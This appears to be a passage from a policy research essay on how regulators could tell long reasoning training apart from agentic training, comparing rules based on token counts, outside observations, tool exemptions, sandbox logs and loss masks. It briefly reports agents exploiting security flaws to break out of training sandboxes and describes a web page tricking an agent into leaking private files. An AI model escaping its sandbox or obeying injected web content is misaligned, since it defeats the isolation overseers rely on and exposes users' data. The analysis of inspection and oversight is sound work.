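Response length in tokens has the weakest connection to long-term goals, but it may have some. A model that proves theorems may have to spend 20,000 tokens on a lemma that becomes useful only at the end, so training can reward patience, intermediate goals and not settling for an easy answer. The agents that kept improving beyond 70 turns suggest that these habits might carry over to action. But that experiment measured how many bugs the agents fixed, so it doesn't show whether they would act to gain something after the task.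 Researchers could test this by letting a model give up some of its score on the current problem for an advantage on later ones, and checking whether long reasoning training made it more likely to do so.

The business plan is a harder case for the exemption. Carlsmith notes that developers can use short episodes to train models to pursue long-term goals, and this episode would do so in under two minutes, without any outside observations. If the grader rewards plans for their expected profit over ten years, the model learns to compare actions by their distant consequences. That closely matches Cohen and colleagues' proposed definition of a long-term planning agent, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans, regardless of how long the training episode lasts. Single-turn mathematics is different because a proof has no consequences for the grader to predict.

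### Exempting reasoning training or covering it

The case for an exemption is strongest for problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming puzzles. While training on these problems, the model cannot affect the outside world, and its reward does not depend on later events. If a limit is meant to keep models from learning to control their surroundings for distant rewards, this training gives them no practice at it. The main evidence against the exemption comes from Kimi-Dev, but the model in that experiment had also learned from simulated agent sessions.

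Someone who wants to cover reasoning training can reply that the test should be how close the finished model is to being a capable agent, not what it practiced. Kimi-Dev needed only 100 recordings to match an agent trained on 5,016. A developer could therefore do all of the expensive training under the exemption, then turn the model into an agent with a small final step of imitation training. A rule about reinforcement learning would not cover that step, and an inspector might easily overlook it.

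This reply is right about how easily a reasoning model can become an agent, but it would justify covering far more than reasoning. Kimi-Dev's training on bug reports and code changes also made it a better agent, and presumably so did the general text Qwen had learned from before that. A rule that covered everything that contributes to a later agent's ability would limit training in general, which thresholds on computation already do more directly. Long reasoning also doesn't appear to supply most of an agent's ability, since V4.1-Flash performs much better as an agent than a model that reasons about as well.

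A regulator could therefore reasonably exempt training a model to reason about checkable problems, however long the reasoning, without assuming that the resulting model is only a tool. The exemption would depend on what the model does during training. A developer who later adds recordings of agents, or a planner like FLARE, would need separate permission for the resulting agent.

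## Which combinations of declared quantities work better

A regulator that wants to exempt long reasoning from a limit on agentic training needs a rule that inspectors can apply to a developer's records. A rule based on token counts or outside observations alone misclassifies some episodes, but a rule could combine the two or account for which tools the model used. The eight episodes below can be used to compare such rules. Their figures are invented, but published training runs contain similar episodes.

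| Episode | Tokens in full transcript | Outside observations | Should a rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long proof without tools | 60,000 | 0 | No |
| Coding puzzle, graded afterwards | 25,000 | 0 | No |
| Mathematics with Python | 12,000 | 6 | No |
| Lean proving | 180,000 | 300 | No |
| Three-search question | 3,100 | 3 | Yes |
| 30-call web search | 40,000 | 30 | Yes |
| 500-step software task | 400,000 | 500 | Yes |
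| Research divided among 20 sub-agents | 415,000 | 300 | Yes |

The last column involves judgement. Python and Lean episodes are agentic by definition, because the model acts, gets a result and acts again. They get a "no" because the results concern only the calculation or the proof, so the model doesn't practise exploring or changing anything else. The three-search question gets a "yes", although a regulator who worries only about long episodes might allow it.

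### Five rules on eight episodes

The first rule flags any episode above 50,000 tokens. The second flags any episode with an outside observation. The third flags only episodes that meet both conditions. The fourth flags any episode with an outside observation from something other than a closed calculator or proof checker. Under the fifth, developers declare how tokens and tool calls are distributed within each family of tasks, and a reviewer assesses the figures without a fixed cut-off. The column for the fifth rule is a guess at what a sensible reviewer would do.

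| Episode | Tokens alone | Observations alone | Tokens, if any observations | Observations, with exemptions | Declared distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long proof | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Coding puzzle | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mathematics with Python | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Lean proving | Flag (wrong) | Flag (wrong) | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Unclear |
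| Three-search question | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Unclear |
| 30-call web search | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Probably flag |
| Software task | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Sub-agents | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Errors | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Up to 2 |

A different choice of episodes would change the totals, so the kinds of error matter more than their number.

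If the rule counts only tokens, the proof and the Lean episode exceed the threshold because they contain so much writing, while both web searches stay below it because their queries and results are short. Raising the threshold to 200,000 tokens would fix the two false positives, but both searches would still pass. The rule's main attraction is that an inspector would need only token counts and an agreed definition of an episode.

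Even then, the inspector has to look at the right transcript. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training only the lead agent of a team, while the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Suppose the lead in the example has a transcript of 15,000 tokens and each of the 20 sub-agents has one of 20,000. An inspector who read only the transcript of the model in training would see 15,000 tokens and pass the episode.

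Counting observations alone correctly classifies all four single-turn and web episodes, and wrongly flags only Python and Lean. The inspector would need a record of which text came from outside and whether it arrived before the model finished. The rule also handles sub-agents well. Moonshot AI's sub-agents are not being trained, so their reports are outside observations even on a literal reading, and the lead agent has at least 20 observations. But if the sub-agents had only drafted parts of a proof, this reading would flag pure reasoning. To avoid that error, the inspector would have to treat the team as one system.

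A limit above zero would depend much more on how the regulator counts. *Kimi K2.5* limits episodes by "critical steps", which include only the longest branch of parallel work:

critical steps = Σ over stages (lead's steps + steps of the busiest sub-agent)

If the lead launches 20 sub-agents at once and each makes 15 searches, the team takes 301 steps but only 16 critical steps before the lead writes its answer. The team would therefore exceed a limit of 50 if all steps counted, but not if only critical steps did. Actual teams can be larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists reported maximums of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

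Counting tokens only in episodes with outside observations exempts the long proof, however long it gets. The Python episode also passes, but only because it is short. The rule wrongly flags the Lean episode and misses both searches. Since the threshold no longer affects single-turn reasoning, the regulator could lower it to 20,000 tokens, which would catch the 30-call search. At a threshold of zero, the rule would be the same as counting observations alone.

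The drawback is that the rule exempts a 60,000-token proof but not the same proof with one call to a calculator, which would give developers a reason to remove harmless tools from long reasoning. The rule can also treat light tool use more strictly than heavy use. Of the two models that learned to use Python by imitation, it would flag the one that made about one call per problem and pass the one that made 29. An inspector would also need the records that both simpler rules require.

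Exempting closed tools removes every error in the table, but this is partly because the same judgement, that Python and Lean are harmless, determined both the right answers and the exemptions. A regulator who regards all tool use as agentic would count two errors with the exemption and none for observations alone. The inspector would also need a list of the tools, the settings of the environment they ran in, and evidence that they stayed closed during training.

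Declared distributions handle mixed training runs best. A developer cannot hide long agentic episodes by adding thousands of arithmetic problems, because the two belong to different families. But percentiles alone can miss the longest episodes. Suppose a family has 1,000 episodes, of which 950 make 3 calls each and 50 make 400 each. The median and the 95th percentile are both 3, but the 50 long episodes make 88% of all calls. A reviewer would need the maximum and the total as well as the percentiles, and a random sample of the underlying records to check them against.

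The reviewer would also rely heavily on the names of the families. The Lean episode and the team of sub-agents both make 300 calls, and only the task description shows that one is proving a theorem and the other is searching the web. Without a cut-off, developers could not be sure in advance whether a run was allowed, and two reviewers might decide differently. But a period of declarations could give a regulator that doesn't yet know what normal training looks like the evidence to set a better threshold later.

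### Sandbox logs

Four of the five rules require some record of what the model received from outside, and large developers may already keep one. DeepSeek runs its agents on a platform called DSec, which creates sandboxes, isolated environments where a model's commands can run without affecting other systems. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DSec offers four kinds of sandbox, from simple function calls to full virtual machines. One cluster could run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, and by the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, training needed millions.

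For each sandbox, DeepSeek's DSec platform keeps an ordered log of every command and its results. If another job interrupts training, DSec can return the saved results when training resumes, so that commands that would do damage if run twice aren't repeated. Engineers can also use the log to trace what caused each change and replay an old session exactly.

An inspector could use such a log to count outside observations. A result counts if the model received it and then wrote more text in the same episode. In the 500-step software task, the log would alternate between commands and results, and almost every result would count. The inspector could also replay a random sample of sessions to check whether the commands produce the recorded results.

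The log alone isn't enough, because it is organised by sandbox and was not designed for this count. It may include setup commands that software ran before the model started. Saved results that DSec returns after an interruption should not count twice. Some tools, such as a search engine, may run outside the sandbox and leave no entry in its log. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a software layer that converts every interaction from agents built on different harnesses into a common format for training. Counting from that record would probably be easier, with the sandbox log as a check.

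The use of sandboxes is weak evidence that training is agentic. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes training a model on Python puzzles that it answered in a single response. More than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once, but only to test the finished programs, with up to 15 tests per puzzle. Likewise, He and colleagues built a sandbox to test their reasoning models' answers, and it stopped any test that used more than 50 gigabytes of memory.

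Grading can involve more sandbox activity than agentic training. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 500 puzzles, and each answer goes through 15 tests, the sandboxes run 120,000 tests and the model receives no outside observations. A hundred web searches of 30 calls each involve only 3,000 calls, but every result reaches the model. An inspector who counted sandboxes, or measured the computing power they used, would pick out the puzzles instead of the web searches.

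The order of events separates the two cases, since grading starts only after the model has written its last token. DeepSeek also logs each token as the model writes it, so an inspector could compare that log with the sandbox log to see whether the model wrote anything after receiving a test result. The two logs would need matching clocks or episode numbers, which a regulator could require for approval.

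### Loss masks

The training data contain a second record of outside text, in the mask that keeps tool output out of the loss. In the Agent-R1 framework, Cheng and colleagues write the loss in this general form:

loss = −Σ m × A × log p

The sum runs over the tokens. A is the credit a token receives, p is the probability the model gave it, and m is the mask, which is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for everything else. Text from a tool therefore adds nothing to the loss, but the zeros remain in the data as a record of that text.

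This record is useful because a developer who falsified it would probably damage the training. In the three-search question, the model writes 300 tokens and reads 2,800. If the developer marked all of them as the model's own to hide the searches, 90% of the tokens in the loss would come from web pages, and training would reward or punish the model for text it didn't write. The developer could use an accurate mask for training and show inspectors a false one, but the false mask would have to match the sandbox log and the token log.

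Other records in the training code could support the count. Cheng and colleagues store each step separately, with what the model saw, what it did and the feedback it received. An inspector of that system should count the feedback entries, since a mask that covers only one step may contain no tool output. Tao and colleagues calculate a separate reward for each tool call in their search agents, so counting the rewards also gives the number of calls.

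Developers also mask tokens for reasons unrelated to tools. *INTELLECT-3* masked a model's whole answer if the sandbox grading it failed. DeepSeek masks tokens from outdated versions of the model. An inspector who counted every masked block as a tool result would therefore mistakenly record observations in single-turn puzzles.

| Record | What an inspector can learn | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
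| Sandbox log | Which commands ran, in what order, and their results | Tests run by the grader, repeated results, tools outside the sandbox |
| Token log | When the model was writing | Contains no tool output |
| Loss mask | Which tokens training left out | Failed sandboxes, outdated tokens |

None of these records is reliable alone, but they serve different purposes, and a false account of an episode would have to be consistent across all of them.

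### Which tools to exempt

The main objection to exempting calculators and proof checkers is that developers could stretch these categories to cover almost anything. Python can serve as a calculator, but with internet access it can also read websites and send email. Lean is a proof checker, but it is also a full programming language that can open files and start other programs. DeepSeek's Lean tests also included a search engine for proof steps, and a developer might argue that an exemption for that tool covers other search engines.

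Existing classifications don't settle which tools to exempt. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency NIST after a 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, groups tools by purpose. It lists calculators and simulations under reasoning, but puts a sandboxed code interpreter under action, alongside logins and phone calls. An exemption for "reasoning tools" based on this grouping would cover the calculator in the Countdown puzzle but not the Python code that does the same arithmetic.

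People also disagree about individual tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 publicly available tools into the NIST categories. Human experts agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. An exemption for closed tools depends on whether a tool gives access to a narrow environment or an open one, and on that question they agreed only 72% of the time, not far above chance.

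The best reply is to define exempt tools by what they can reach and change, and to ignore what developers call them. A web search reaches outside information without changing anything. A command line in a software project may reach nothing outside but can change every file in it. An exempt tool should do neither:

| Tool | Reaches outside information | Changes anything beyond the calculation or proof | Exempt |
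|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | Yes |
| Python without network or file access | No | No | Yes |
| Lean with a fixed library | No | No | Yes |
| Python with internet access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web search | Yes | No | No |
| Command line in a software project | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Simulated email | No | Yes, in the simulation | No |

This would narrow the exemption considerably. In Stein's data, reasoning tools of all kinds made up 13% of published tools and 3% of downloads, and only some of them would meet both conditions. Public tools are not a sample of the tools developers use in training, but the figures suggest that a narrow exemption would leave most tool use covered.

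Isolation alone isn't a sufficient test, as the simulated email tool shows. DeepSeek trains its agents with imitations of office software and business systems that copy the real products' inputs and outputs. Messages in such a system reach nobody, but the model still learns to send them. A rule that exempted every isolated environment would exempt most agentic training, including the 500-step software task if its sandbox had no internet access. The table therefore counts changes inside a simulation.

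Developers can build a closed Python environment. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a sandbox for grading programs that blocks network access, control of other processes and arbitrary use of files. The sandbox monitors each program's requests to the operating system, and stops immediately if it fails to remove the program's special permissions. A regulator could require the same restrictions for any exempt interpreter.

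Restrictions on what a tool can do matter more than how it is labelled. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers declare whether a tool only reads, can destroy data, or deals with the outside world. It treats these declarations as hints, because a tool labelled read-only could still delete files, and relies on sandboxes and network controls for firm guarantees. It also assumes that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. This convention would suit a regulator well because it puts the burden on the toolmaker to show otherwise.

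The project also points out that a tool's risk depends on what else is available in the same session. An agent that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages can be tricked by a web page into leaking the files, even if each tool is harmless alone. An exemption should therefore apply to an episode only if every tool in it qualifies. For example, an episode with a calculator and web search should not be exempt, even though one with only the calculator would be.

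Models may also break out of a closed environment. After agents exploited security flaws during training, DeepSeek gave each sandbox its own limits on file and network access. It also counted an attempt as failed if the agent crashed its environment. An inspector would have to check for escapes while training was under way, since a description of the sandbox written beforehand could be wrong. If the logs showed that a model had got outside information through an exempt tool, the exemption would no longer apply to the episodes where that happened.

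### Errors that remain

All five rules would allow the ten-year business plan, because its reward for thinking about distant consequences cannot be detected from the length or the number of calls. A regulator would have to examine what the reward measures to catch it.

Developers could also break agentic training into single responses. A recording of a 500-step software task contains 500 points at which an agent chose what to do next. A developer could turn each point into a separate prompt containing everything that came before it, and reward the model for choosing a good next command. No command would run, so each episode would have zero outside observations. The token rule might flag the longest prompts if prompt tokens counted towards the total, but a rule based on observations would pass all 500. Treating the whole task as one episode wouldn't help, because the model in training never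 carried out the task. An inspector could notice the tool results inside the prompts, but ordinary prompts also contain long documents and bug reports.

Declared distributions of tokens and calls also don't measure the size of an action's effects. A script that changes 200 files can return a single line, while an agent that reads 200 web pages may change nothing. Neither would qualify for an exemption, because the script changes files and the agent reaches outside information, but the exemption test doesn't rank them by danger. Reviewers of the declared distributions could ask about effects separately.

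Every rule depends on the developer disclosing the run. Logs and masks make it harder to lie about an episode that an inspector knows about, but they provide no evidence about a run whose records the developer never hands over. They also don't cover what happens after training, when someone can put a model whose training complied with every rule into a harness with unrestricted tools.
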